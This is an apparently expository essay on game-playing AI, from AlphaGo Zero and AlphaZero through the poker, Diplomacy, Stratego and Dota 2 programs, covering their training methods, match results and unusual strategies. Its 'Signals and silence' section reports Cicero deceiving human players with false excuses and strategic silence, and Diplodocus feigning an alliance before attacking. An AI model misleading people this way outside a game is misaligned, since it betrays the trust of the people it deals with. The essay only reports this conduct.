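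During training, the program used its search to improve the network. For each move of a self-play game, it ran 1,600 simulations, which usually found a better move than the network's first guess. It then adjusted the network so that next time the first guess would be closer to what the search had found. Write *v* for the network's estimate of the result and *z* for the actual result. For each move *a*, write *p(a)* for the network's probability and *π(a)* for the probability that the search gave it. Apart from a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, training reduced

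*(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)*

The first part of the formula is small when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those from the search. The formula doesn't include human moves, so if AlphaGo Zero arrived at a human idea, it was because the idea helped it win against itself.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned from human data and had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

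During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human Go theory. Go players have developed standard corner sequences, called joseki, that give both sides a satisfactory result. Silver and colleagues tracked five that are common in professional play. All five appeared in the self-play games, though some became rarer as training continued. Ten hours in, the program most often played a weak corner sequence. At 47 hours it most often played a sequence that professionals also use, but it later switched to a variation that was new to them.

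Silver later said that AlphaGo Zero had first discovered all the joseki that humans played and then discarded some of them, but the paper documents only five. The paper also shows that the program learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn very early about ladders, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

When a program abandons a joseki, a standard corner sequence, that is weaker evidence against the sequence than a rollout would be. The value of a corner sequence depends on the rest of the board, and a program playing itself can abandon one for an alternative that works only slightly better against its own replies. The 100–0 result shows that AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player overall, but not which of its corner sequences helped it win.

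Michael Redmond, a professional Go player who has studied AlphaGo's games at length, thought people might still handle a few joseki better than an earlier version of AlphaGo because generations of players had analysed them thoroughly. In Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans*, he adds that this is hard to check because the program tended to avoid those sequences when playing itself.

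### The early 3-3 invasion

The best-known change to corner play concerned the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from each side of the corner. Players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, one line further from each side. The opponent can then invade at 3-3 and take the corner territory, but the traditional continuation gives the player with the 4-4 stone a strong wall facing the rest of the board. Teachers told players to save the invasion for later because such a wall is especially valuable early in the game, when most of the board is empty.

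AlphaGo often invaded corners almost immediately. In *Innovations of AlphaGo* (2017), Baker and Fan explain that AlphaGo left out several exchanges from the textbook sequence. Those exchanges secure the invader's corner but also strengthen the opponent's wall. Without them, the corner is slightly less safe, but the opponent's wall is much less useful, and the invader can still choose later between finishing the sequence and escaping along the side.

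The old advice against an early invasion was sound if the usual continuation followed. That continuation made the invasion bad, but experts had blamed the invasion itself. A player who copied AlphaGo's first move and then played the textbook exchanges would still get the poor result that teachers warned about.

How often AlphaGo played the early 3-3 invasion also depended on the opponent and the version of the program. In a count published by the American Go Association, Redmond found the move in only two of the 60 Master games against professionals. He found about 40 in a series of 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself. Professionals soon began trying the move in tournaments, but their results were not clearly better at first.

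In another example from Baker and Fan, AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line. According to a Go saying, the fourth line brings influence, the third territory and the second only defeat. The six stones earned about four points of territory and gave White strength towards the centre, but they also kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo gradually reduced the value of White's influence from above and below. The saying describes what a row of stones usually earns by itself, while the value network assesses the whole board, including how useful a wall is to the opponent.

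Some of AlphaGo's self-play moves remained unexplained. Fan opens one commentary in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* by telling readers that White's 20th move is not a misprint. Redmond said that many players gave up on explaining the openings, and he thought AlphaGo might sometimes be making mistakes. Opening moves are the hardest to judge because they are furthest from the result, so even a very strong program can misjudge them. Later work on attacking Go programs found much larger errors in other kinds of position.

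### AlphaZero against Stockfish

At the end of 2017 AlphaZero played a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. It won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. AlphaZero and Stockfish each had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into deciding when it should spend longer on a move. Tord Romstad, one of its original authors, also pointed out that DeepMind had used a year-old version with too little memory for storing analysed positions. Stockfish had no library of prepared openings. There was also no obvious way to match the hardware, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

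DeepMind answered most of these objections in a longer paper in December 2018, although the two programs still ran on different hardware. In a match of 1,000 games, each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had much more memory than before. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening library, and won matches that started from openings chosen in advance.

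Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish in the first match and about 57% in the second. The second figure is the better estimate of its advantage under serious conditions. In that match, Stockfish still drew or won more than four games in five, so conventional computer chess could usually withstand AlphaZero's unusual ideas. These scores measure the strength of the whole program, not whether any particular sacrifice was correct.

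### Sacrifices, rook pawns and a queen in the corner

AlphaZero's style of play attracted as much attention as its results. Hassabis, a strong chess player, told a conference in 2017 that it played in "a third, almost alien, way", like neither a human nor a conventional program. MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero's “Alien” Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI* reports two of his examples. In one game, AlphaZero offered a bishop and its queen for a positional advantage and eventually won. In another, it moved its queen into a corner of the board.

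Chess players learn to count a pawn as one point, a bishop as about three and a queen as nine, so giving up a bishop and a queen means losing about 12 points. People usually make large sacrifices only when they can see a forced checkmate or a way to win the pieces back. AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices often brought no such immediate gain. Instead, the opponent's pieces might be stuck behind their own pawns for the next twenty moves, leaving AlphaZero with more pieces in play.

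The queen in the corner is similar. A queen controls the most squares from the middle of the board, so the corner is normally among its worst places. But a queen there can press along a whole diagonal, and the opponent's smaller pieces have trouble attacking it. If that diagonal leads to something important, the queen's control of other squares matters less.

AlphaZero also often advanced its rook pawns, the pawns on the board's edges. Beginners learn not to do this early, because it does little for the centre and can expose their own king. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan made the advance a main theme of *Game Changer*, their 2019 book on AlphaZero's games. When the pawn gets close to the opposing king, it takes away escape squares and is often hard to remove. The king may then remain in danger for the rest of the game, even after the players have exchanged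 most of their pieces.

Hassabis suspected that AlphaZero benefited from neither assigning fixed values to pieces nor trying to minimise losses. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) explains that its reward depended only on the game's result. A queen therefore mattered only as far as having one changed the expected result, which left AlphaZero free to sacrifice it. The program could still have had an estimate of what a queen was worth.

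### How much of the play was strange

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could read human concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, and found many that a chess teacher would recognise. The concepts they tested ranged from whether a player has a passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop, to mobility, king safety and an overall judgement of the position. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, co-wrote the paper.

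For a position *x*, let *h(x)* be the list of numbers that the network computes at one of its layers. The researchers looked for weights *w* and a constant *b* that would make

*w · h(x) + b*

as close as possible to the value of the concept in that position. They allowed only a simple weighted sum, and favoured sums that used few of the numbers, so that the test itself could not do much of the work. They repeated it for every concept, at each layer and at many stages of training. If a concept was easier to read from a layer inside the network than from the board the network received as input, the network had probably computed something relevant to it.

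Many concepts passed this test. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the main predictor was material, the pieces each side has. King safety and mobility became important only later. AlphaZero therefore learned something like the value of pieces without anyone telling it to, and then learned when other features mattered more, which is roughly how human players progress.

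McGrath and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. The concepts did not completely reconstruct what the network had computed, and a successful test shows only that information about a concept is present, not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. The method also searches only for ideas that people already have, so it would miss any that they lack.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for those missing ideas. The researchers compared mathematical features of AlphaZero's games with those of human games and found some that occurred only in AlphaZero's. They then extracted concepts from the network, kept those that were absent from human play and that another program could learn, and showed examples to four leading grandmasters. Together, the two studies suggest that AlphaZero had learned much of what human experts knew and some things they did not.

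AlphaZero's openings were mostly familiar too. DeepMind's 2017 paper reports that AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the openings most common in human games and played each frequently at some stage of training. In a few hours of self-play, it had arrived at many of the first moves that humans had settled on over centuries. Its strange moves tended to come later in the game, and the games commentators shared most widely were those with spectacular sacrifices.

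Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network, without search, on positions from professional Go games, which gives a rough measure of how often the machine agreed with people. After three days of training, its first choice matched the professional's move 49.0% of the time, and a larger network reached 51.3% after 40 days. A network trained to predict human moves reached only 54.3%.

AlphaGo Zero matched professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a network trained to imitate people. This small gap is more informative than AlphaGo Zero's disagreement with professionals about half the time, because many positions have several reasonable moves and even an imitating network often picks a different one. Most of AlphaGo Zero's disagreements may therefore have looked ordinary. But the percentages count every disagreement equally, whether it was a routine alternative or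 a move as unlikely as Move 37.

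## 2017 to 2026: poker, Diplomacy and Stratego

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, so the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs and on what they would have done with other hands. A good move in Go or chess, where both players see the whole board, is good however often a player would make it.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. Anyone who always plays rock loses to paper, and any other fixed choice can be beaten the same way. Facebook (2019) explains in its account of the poker program Pluribus that the equilibrium is to choose each option at random with equal probability, which no opponent can beat on average. Poker also requires random choices, but with far more decisions and unequal probabilities. A strong strategy gives a probability for each action, for every hand and every history of bets. It might go all-in on a worthless hand 5% of the time, and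 an observer can't judge that bet without knowing what the strategy does the other 95% of the time.

### Learning from regret

The strongest poker programs of the 2010s found these probabilities with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against a copy of itself, then goes back over its decisions and works out what each available action would have earned. It can do this because it can calculate how the copy would have replied.

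The regret for an action is what that action would have earned minus what the current strategy earned on average. The program keeps a running total *R(a)* of the regret for each action *a*. In the basic version of the method, the next probabilities are

*probability of a = R(a) / (sum of all positive totals)*

and an action with a negative total gets a probability of zero.

For example, a program with no experience of a situation folds, calls and raises equally often. Folding would have earned 0 chips, calling 60 and raising 150, so the strategy earned 70 on average. Subtracting that average from each result gives regrets of −70, −10 and +80, and next time the program always raises. The opponent is learning too, and begins to call more of those raises. Now folding is worth 0, calling 50 and raising only 20. The program's strategy earned 20, and adding the new regrets to the old ones gives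 totals of −90, +20 and +80. The program then calls 20% of the time and raises 80%.

The probabilities keep swinging as each side reacts to the other, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average over all the simulated hands approaches an equilibrium. The calculation does not favour bets of a normal size.

### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how they used this method in Libratus, a program for two-player Texas hold 'em with no limit on bets. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the game. The Gradient's *Libratus* reports that the program won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with 99.98% statistical significance. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. Over the whole match, Libratus won about 17,600 big blinds.

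Two-player no-limit hold 'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve directly. Brown and Sandholm first made the game smaller by allowing only certain bet sizes and treating similar hands as identical. Grouping the hands reduced 2.4 billion possibilities in the last betting round to 1.25 million. Regret minimisation on this smaller game produced a "blueprint", a plan that was detailed for the early rounds and rough for the later ones.

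From the third of the four betting rounds, Libratus calculated a finer strategy for the rest of the hand during play. A real opponent could profit by departing from the blueprint, so the calculation let an imaginary opponent choose, for every set of cards it might hold, between playing on against the new strategy and taking the amount those cards were worth under the blueprint. To do well against this opponent, the new strategy had to avoid giving any set of cards much more than the blueprint did.

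When a professional made a bet that was not on the list of allowed sizes, Libratus repeated the calculation with the actual bet included. Earlier programs had rounded such bets to the nearest size on their list. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) reported tests in which recalculating left a program much less exploitable than rounding.

A third part of the program filled gaps in the blueprint overnight, using the professionals' bets to decide where it needed more detail. The result therefore applies to Libratus with its nightly repairs, and a fixed strategy might have done worse. Noam Brown recalled in an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues that the professionals also had help, because each evening they received a record of every hand Libratus had held, including those normally kept hidden.

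The original Libratus paper describes no neural network, although Dharna and colleagues call the program neural-network-based. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), Libratus played the first half of each hand from a lookup table, called its blueprint, that took millions of processor-core hours to compute. Its strange bets came from an approximate equilibrium calculation, which makes them easier to explain than a move that AlphaGo chose with the help of a value network.

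### Why a huge bet works

Most players at the time bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus often bet more than the pot, which players call an overbet, and Scharre reports bets of up to twenty times the pot. Brown remembered professionals taking five minutes to decide whether to call with the second-best possible hand.

A simplified last round of betting shows why these bets work. The pot contains *p* chips. The bettor has either a sure winner or a worthless hand, and the caller has a hand that beats only a bluff. The bettor can bet *b* chips, and the caller then calls or folds. Ganzfried and Yusuf's small poker game has the same form, with a bet of three times the pot.

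Let *x* be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins *p + b* against a bluff and loses *b* against a winner, so calling and folding are equally good when

*x(p + b) = (1 − x)b*, which gives *x = b / (p + 2b)*

Let *c* be the share of bets that the caller calls. A bluff wins *p* when the caller folds and loses *b* when the caller calls, so bluffing breaks even when

*(1 − c)p = cb*, which gives *c = p / (p + b)*

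If 20% of the bettor's hands are sure winners, each of those hands wins the pot plus, on average, *cb* more. Bluffs break even, and the bettor gives up with the remaining hands. The expected result is *0.2(p + cb)*. With 100 chips in the pot, this gives:

| Bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets the caller calls | Bettor's expected chips per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 30% | 57.1% | 28.6 |
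| 200 | 40% | 33.3% | 33.3 |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 9.1% | 38.2 |

Without betting, the bettor would win the pot with the best 20% of hands, making 20 chips per hand on average. The larger bet earns more because it allows more bluffs. Since the caller does equally well by folding, the bettor's expected result is the same as if the caller folded every time. Every bet would then win the 100-chip pot, and the bettor can bet with 38.2% of hands at the large size but only 28.6% at the small one.

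In the model, the bettor knows whether the hand will win, and the caller never has a strong hand and cannot raise. The bettor also needs enough chips to make the bet and enough worthless hands to bluff with. In real poker, a good hand is rarely certain to win. A huge bet with a good but not great hand makes players with weaker hands fold and gets called mostly by those with better ones, so overbets suit situations where the bettor's possible hands are either very strong or very weak.

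Most of the bet sizes that Brown and Sandholm allowed Libratus were simple fractions or multiples of the pot, based on what earlier poker programs had commonly bet. Libratus calculated how often to use each size and with which hands.

### Why experts avoided overbets

Brown's explanation is that experts associated overbets with bad players, who often went all in for no good reason. The same model shows how expensive that can be. Consider a player who bluffs with 30% of all hands, in addition to betting the 20% that are sure winners, against an opponent who has noticed and always calls. The expected results are

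*Bet of 75: 0.2 × 175 − 0.3 × 75 = 12.5 chips*

*Bet of 1,000: 0.2 × 1,100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −80 chips*

Bluffing too often by the same margin loses much more with the larger bet. A player who overbets only with sure winners gains nothing by it, because an observant opponent always folds and the player wins the same 20 chips as without betting.

The experts' rule against overbets was therefore reasonable for a player who could not keep bluffs and strong hands in the right proportion. But the rule was too broad, since overbets are not bad in themselves, and professionals later began to use them.

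People find it hard to mix their bets in the right proportions. Scharre reports that Daniel McAulay, one of the four professionals, told Wired that Libratus split its bets among three, four or five sizes and that no human could do the same. Each extra size needs its own balance of strong hands and bluffs. A person also has to choose at random without falling into a pattern, while a program can generate a random number.

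### Pluribus and the six-player game

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player hold 'em. A player who follows an equilibrium cannot lose on average in a two-player game, but this is no longer true with more players, so the case for Pluribus rests on its results. Facebook illustrates the problem with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be far from everyone else. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each player picks a point from a different arrangement, they may end up close together.

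Pluribus learned its basic strategy, called the blueprint, by playing against itself for eight days on one 64-core server, which would cost less than $150 at typical cloud prices. During a game it looked only a few moves ahead. Beyond that point, it assumed that each player could follow the blueprint or one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. A plan that worked against only one of these four strategies would score badly. Before acting, Pluribus also calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets did not give away its actual hand.

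In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. It won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands after a statistical correction that removed much of the luck of the cards. The reported p-value was 0.021, so a program with no advantage would do at least this well about 2% of the time. Brown said in Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* that elite professionals hope to beat weaker players by about this much.

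Three professionals also played 5,000 hands each against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias lost 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands, Chris Ferguson 2.5 and Linus Loeliger 0.5, with standard errors of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.0. Any one of these losses could have been bad luck, but the average loss of 2.3 is slightly more than twice its standard error of about 1.0, which is fair evidence that Pluribus was better. Loeliger, whom many considered the best player in the world at this form of poker, may have been its equal.

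Pluribus followed some human conventions and broke others. Players generally consider "limping", or matching the big blind instead of raising or folding, a mistake for everyone except the player who has already paid half of it. Pluribus tried limping early in training and gradually stopped. But it made "donk bets" much more often than professionals did. This is players' disparaging name for calling at the end of one betting round and then betting first in the next.

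Pluribus's win is weaker evidence for donk betting than the calculation above is for overbets, because the match did not measure how much each habit contributed. Elias thought Pluribus's main strength was mixing its actions at random, which he said humans try to do but cannot do consistently.

### Diplomacy without messages

In the board game Diplomacy, players hide their intentions rather than cards. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War, and they reveal their orders simultaneously. Alliances matter because a player can rarely advance far without help. In Gunboat Diplomacy, a version without messages, players have to infer each other's plans from the moves.

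In 2022 Meta AI introduced Diplodocus, a program for this version of Diplomacy. Unlike DORA, which learned only from self-play, Diplodocus also trained on human play, but it still developed strategies that experienced players avoided. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who helped develop another Diplomacy program, described several of these strategies to Dharna and colleagues.

Germany is traditionally an army-based power, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game and used them to attack Scandinavia. Fleets could do little to defend Germany, so its western border was open to France. Zijlstra called the strategy extremely effective in practice. Most French players could have attacked but did not, because they thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat.

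The plan was therefore good against the players Diplodocus met, but it could become much worse if players controlling France learned to attack. The fleets also influenced those players' choices, because leaving the border weak made Diplodocus look like a safe neighbour and gave them a strong reason to form an alliance.

In another game Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It moved its existing forces into territory that was easier to defend, later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra said Diplodocus often gave up areas that people considered vital and pushed into safer ones that it did not yet control.

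### The highest average and the most consistent result

Zijlstra adopted some of these ideas. He became more willing to leave his home territory for Scandinavia or Iberia when attacked, and he tried to ally with France early when playing Germany. But he did not copy the full German opening, although he suspected it would improve experienced players' average results, including his own. He hated the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done very well in. Experienced players learn to wait, find out who seems friendly and then commit, which makes their results more consistent.

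Both choices can be rational, because the players may want different things. Imagine a careful opening that scores 30 points in every game, and a bold one that scores 80 points in 45% of games and nothing in the rest. The averages are

*Careful: 30 points*

*Bold: 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 0 = 36 points*

A program that maximises its average score should always choose the bold opening, but a person in a three-game tournament may have a different objective. If 60 points are enough to qualify for the next stage, the careful opening always succeeds, while the bold one fails if all three games go badly, which has a probability of 0.55³, or about 17%. If qualifying takes 100 points, the careful opening never succeeds, while the bold one succeeds if at least two of the three games go well, which has a probability of about 43%.

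Overbets involve a similar trade-off. In the poker model, betting 1,000 chips gives the higher average result, but in about one hand out of 60 the bluff fails and the bettor loses all 1,000. These losses largely even out over 120,000 hands. A professional playing for a month's income may reasonably accept a lower average to avoid them.

Zijlstra's account is one expert's judgement and does not establish how much a human would gain from the German opening. A person who copied the first moves might handle the later ones less well than Diplodocus. The account does show that an expert can believe a machine's strategy does better on average and still have a reason to reject it.

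### Signals and silence

Some of Diplodocus's odd moves were signals. In one game it played Italy and moved into part of Austria's home territory, which players of Gunboat Diplomacy often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's Austrian ones, although the support had no tactical use. When Zijlstra took this as an offer of alliance and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

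Meta AI's other program, Cicero, played the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its designers made its messages match its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it intended to do. Zijlstra gives a strategic reason for this. Other players soon stop believing anyone who lies often, so a lie is useful only occasionally.

Cicero could still withhold the truth. It wrote several possible messages consistent with its plan, and a filter removed any that would harm its position. If it planned to attack another player, the filter could reject every honest message, in which case Cicero sent nothing. It also sometimes went silent when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero.

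On the next turn, if it still needed the ally's help, Cicero often apologised and claimed to have seen the message too late. Zijlstra thought Cicero had learned this excuse from human games, where people often say the same after a silence. Other players frequently forgave it, and Cicero kept both the ally and the better position. Like a bluff, the trick worked less well when Cicero repeated it with the same person.

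### Stratego

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. A Texas hold 'em player can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards, but there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements of Stratego pieces. A program cannot consider each arrangement separately, the way Libratus and Pluribus could consider each poker hand.

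*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned entirely from self-play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games against people on the website Gravon and ranked third there in April 2022. But many of the best players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

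*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes a much stronger program, Ataraxos. It trained on about 163 million games against itself, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, and the team estimates that training DeepNash cost at least $3 million.

One network in Ataraxos arranges the pieces and another chooses moves. Both learn by becoming more likely to repeat decisions that lead to wins. In a game with hidden information, learning this way can make a program cycle through strategies without getting better, like a rock-paper-scissors player who keeps switching to whatever would have won last time. Training therefore penalizes Ataraxos for straying too far from random play and limits how much its strategy can change in one step. The penalty and the step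 size both start large and shrink as the program improves. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became too predictable and often easy to exploit.

A third network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are, based on what each has done so far. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate many plausible versions of the opponent's army. It then tries each candidate move against these versions, plays up to 40 moves ahead, and averages the estimated results. In the human match, it ran 1,000 simulations per move in a little over a second.

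Ataraxos does not simply play the move with the highest estimate. It finds the probabilities that maximise

*expected value − α × (distance from random play) − β × (distance from the move network's probabilities)*

and then picks a move at random with those probabilities. The numbers *α* and *β* control how strongly each distance counts. When the team removed the last term, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it achieved with no search at all. The search had begun to rely on quirks of its own move network that other opponents did not share.

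### What opponents found strange

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He also earned extra money for every win and draw. If the players had been equally strong and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been 17/2¹⁶, or about 0.03%. The games were not independent, because Niemeijer changed his approach during the match, but the margin is too large for that to matter much. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

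Ataraxos arranged its pieces in ways its opponents found strange. It often put valuable pieces near the front, where they were at risk, and bombs in the forward rows. It was also more willing than people to put its flag in a back corner, which human players consider hard to defend. About a third of the time, it did not enclose the flag with bombs. Varying the setup probably kept opponents uncertain, since if a player always hid the flag behind bombs, finding the bombs would reveal the flag. Leaving the flag unenclosed also freed bombs for use elsewhere.

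Ataraxos also played unusually. According to Sokota and colleagues, it used some common bluffs less often than people do and made others that people thought too risky. It kept its scouts, weak pieces that can move any distance in a straight line, until late in the game. When it was losing, it stalled and harassed the opponent in ways that some players considered rude. It also accepted a draw in the opening of one game because playing on had a negative expected value. Its training reward depended only on wins, draws and losses, so rudeness carried no penalty.

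These are players' impressions, and the researchers did not test how much each habit helped. A smaller version of the game gives some idea of what search contributed. In Barrage Stratego, where each side has eight pieces, Niemeijer lost a 50-game series to Ataraxos's networks without search by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. He then lost a second series to the version with search by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had already played 50 games against a very similar opponent.

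Players also said that Ataraxos seemed unnaturally lucky, because it always had the right piece in the right place and its gambles kept paying off. Luck is a poor explanation for its record of 15 wins and one loss. Before gambling, Ataraxos compares the move with the alternatives across many plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces, but its opponent sees only the gamble and its result. Ataraxos also varies its setups, which makes it hard to tell which of its pieces are safe to attack, so opponents sometimes attack a strong piece that looked weak.

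## 2017 to 2019: Dota 2 and the effect of the match rules

Dota 2 is a video game with a large professional scene. Stratego players take turns, but Dota 2 runs continuously and everyone acts at once, so reacting faster than the opponent can be an advantage. In 2017 a program from the research organisation OpenAI beat leading professionals at a one-against-one version, though other players soon found tricks that defeated it. OpenAI then built OpenAI Five for the full team game.

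### Heroes, gold and couriers

Dota 2 has two teams of five players, and each player controls one hero. Three paths called lanes connect the teams' bases, which are in opposite corners of the map. Towers defend the lanes, and computer-controlled soldiers march along them. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base, usually after about 45 minutes. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

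Heroes grow stronger by collecting experience, which improves their abilities, and gold, which buys items. Human teams usually let a few heroes take most of the gold while "support" heroes help them. A dead hero has to wait before returning, unless its player pays gold for a "buyback", which revives it at once. The wait is short early in the game, so players normally save their gold for items. A courier carries items from the shop to the heroes. In the normal game of 2018, each team shared one courier, which opponents could kill.

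### How OpenAI Five learned

Five copies of the same neural network controlled the five heroes. They began by playing at random and learned through self-play, with 80% of games against the latest version of the network and 20% against older versions (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The program used no search.

Each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in a game, so a reward for winning alone makes it hard to tell which ones helped. The team added intermediate rewards for things that players generally consider good. Winning was worth 5 points, each unit of gold 0.006, and destroying a tower between 2.25 and 4.5. A hero lost a point for dying. The team also subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's, and reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for every ten minutes of play.

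At the start of a game, a lead of about 830 gold per hero therefore brought as much reward as winning (830 × 0.006 ≈ 5). In the version that OpenAI (2018) introduced that June, a reward also lost half its value for every five minutes of delay, so a win 15 minutes away was worth eight times as much as one 30 minutes away. A human team gets the same credit for either win, so the program had an extra reason to attack early.

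A setting called "team spirit" determined how far heroes shared their rewards. If *ρ* is a hero's own reward, *m* the team's average and *τ* the team spirit, the hero received

*(1 − τ)ρ + τm*

When *τ* was 0, each hero learned only from its own rewards, which made basic fighting skills easier to learn. The team raised *τ* to 1 during training, so all five heroes eventually received the same reward.

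In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only wins and losses. The program learned more slowly, but still learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently. The intermediate rewards were therefore not essential for learning to play, although the team thought those rewards had probably influenced Five's style.

The final program trained for ten months, while both the game and the match rules changed. To avoid starting again each time, the team altered the existing network in a process they called surgery. When they added a new input, for example, they set its weight to zero at first, so the program played exactly as before until training changed the weight. They tried to introduce new actions and rules gradually, in a growing share of the training games.

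Each copy of the network received some 16,000 numbers about 7.5 times a second, describing what its team could see, including positions, health and items. A human has to move the view or click on things to get the same information. Five could act at most 450 times a minute and averaged 150 to 170 in June 2018, when its reaction time was 80 milliseconds. The final version's reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with roughly 250 for people. OpenAI wrote fixed rules for some tasks, including buying items and steering the courier.

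### From the exhibition to OG

On 5 August 2018 OpenAI Five played an exhibition against five strong players, four of whom had been professionals. It won twice, then lost a game in which the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. Later that month it lost both its games at The International, the most important Dota 2 tournament. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Berner and colleagues also list private matches against professional teams:

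| Date | Opponent | Couriers per team | Five's wins–losses | Length of games (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Exhibition team | 5 | 2–1 | Wins 22, 25; loss 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 5 | 1–2 | Win 17; losses 49, 39 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; Chinese stars | 1 | 0–2 | Losses 52, 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 1 | 3–0 | Wins 49, 48, 32 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 1 | 4–0 | Wins 24, 25, 28, 26 |
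| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 1 | 3–0 | Wins 17, 32, 28 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 1 | 2–0 | Wins 38, 21 |

The whole run of 12 wins is better evidence than the famous victory over OG. If the teams were equal, a given side would win 12 independent games in a row only once in 4,096 attempts on average. Irpan (2019), a researcher who followed the project, noted that one ranking placed OG 11th at the time. OG also chose unusual heroes for the first game to exploit Five's supposed weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*.

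Later that month, OpenAI let the public play against Five for four days. Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%). People abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, and without those the win rate is 99.0%. Only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it. Most of these opponents were far weaker than OG, so the win rate mainly shows that Five had no weakness that ordinary players could easily find.

### What players found strange

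At the exhibition, Five's heroes gathered early and knocked down towers together. Merlini, one of the human players, said in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* that an opponent had attacked him deep in his own territory as soon as the first soldiers met, which is rare in normal play. His teammate Fogged said that human teams stop to consider whether they are stronger, while Five attacked instantly.

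Five also gave support heroes a lot of gold and experience early on. According to OpenAI, this made the team's damage peak sooner, so it could win before its opponents grew strong. Five also repeatedly gave up its own heroes' safest lane to control the opponents' safest lane, which was already the prevailing tactic among professionals. Blitz, a commentator who played in the exhibition, said he had learned it only after eight years.

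OpenAI Five's strangest choice against OG was to pay for buybacks early in the first game. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had seen this in test games, where "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose", according to a match report on the website Eloti Designs. Synced's *Humans Call GG! OpenAI Five Bots Beat Top Pros OG in Dota 2* (2019) reports that observers still thought the buybacks were badly timed.

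Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019) described another difference that people might be able to copy. Human players mostly stay in one lane early in the game, while Five kept moving its heroes between lanes.

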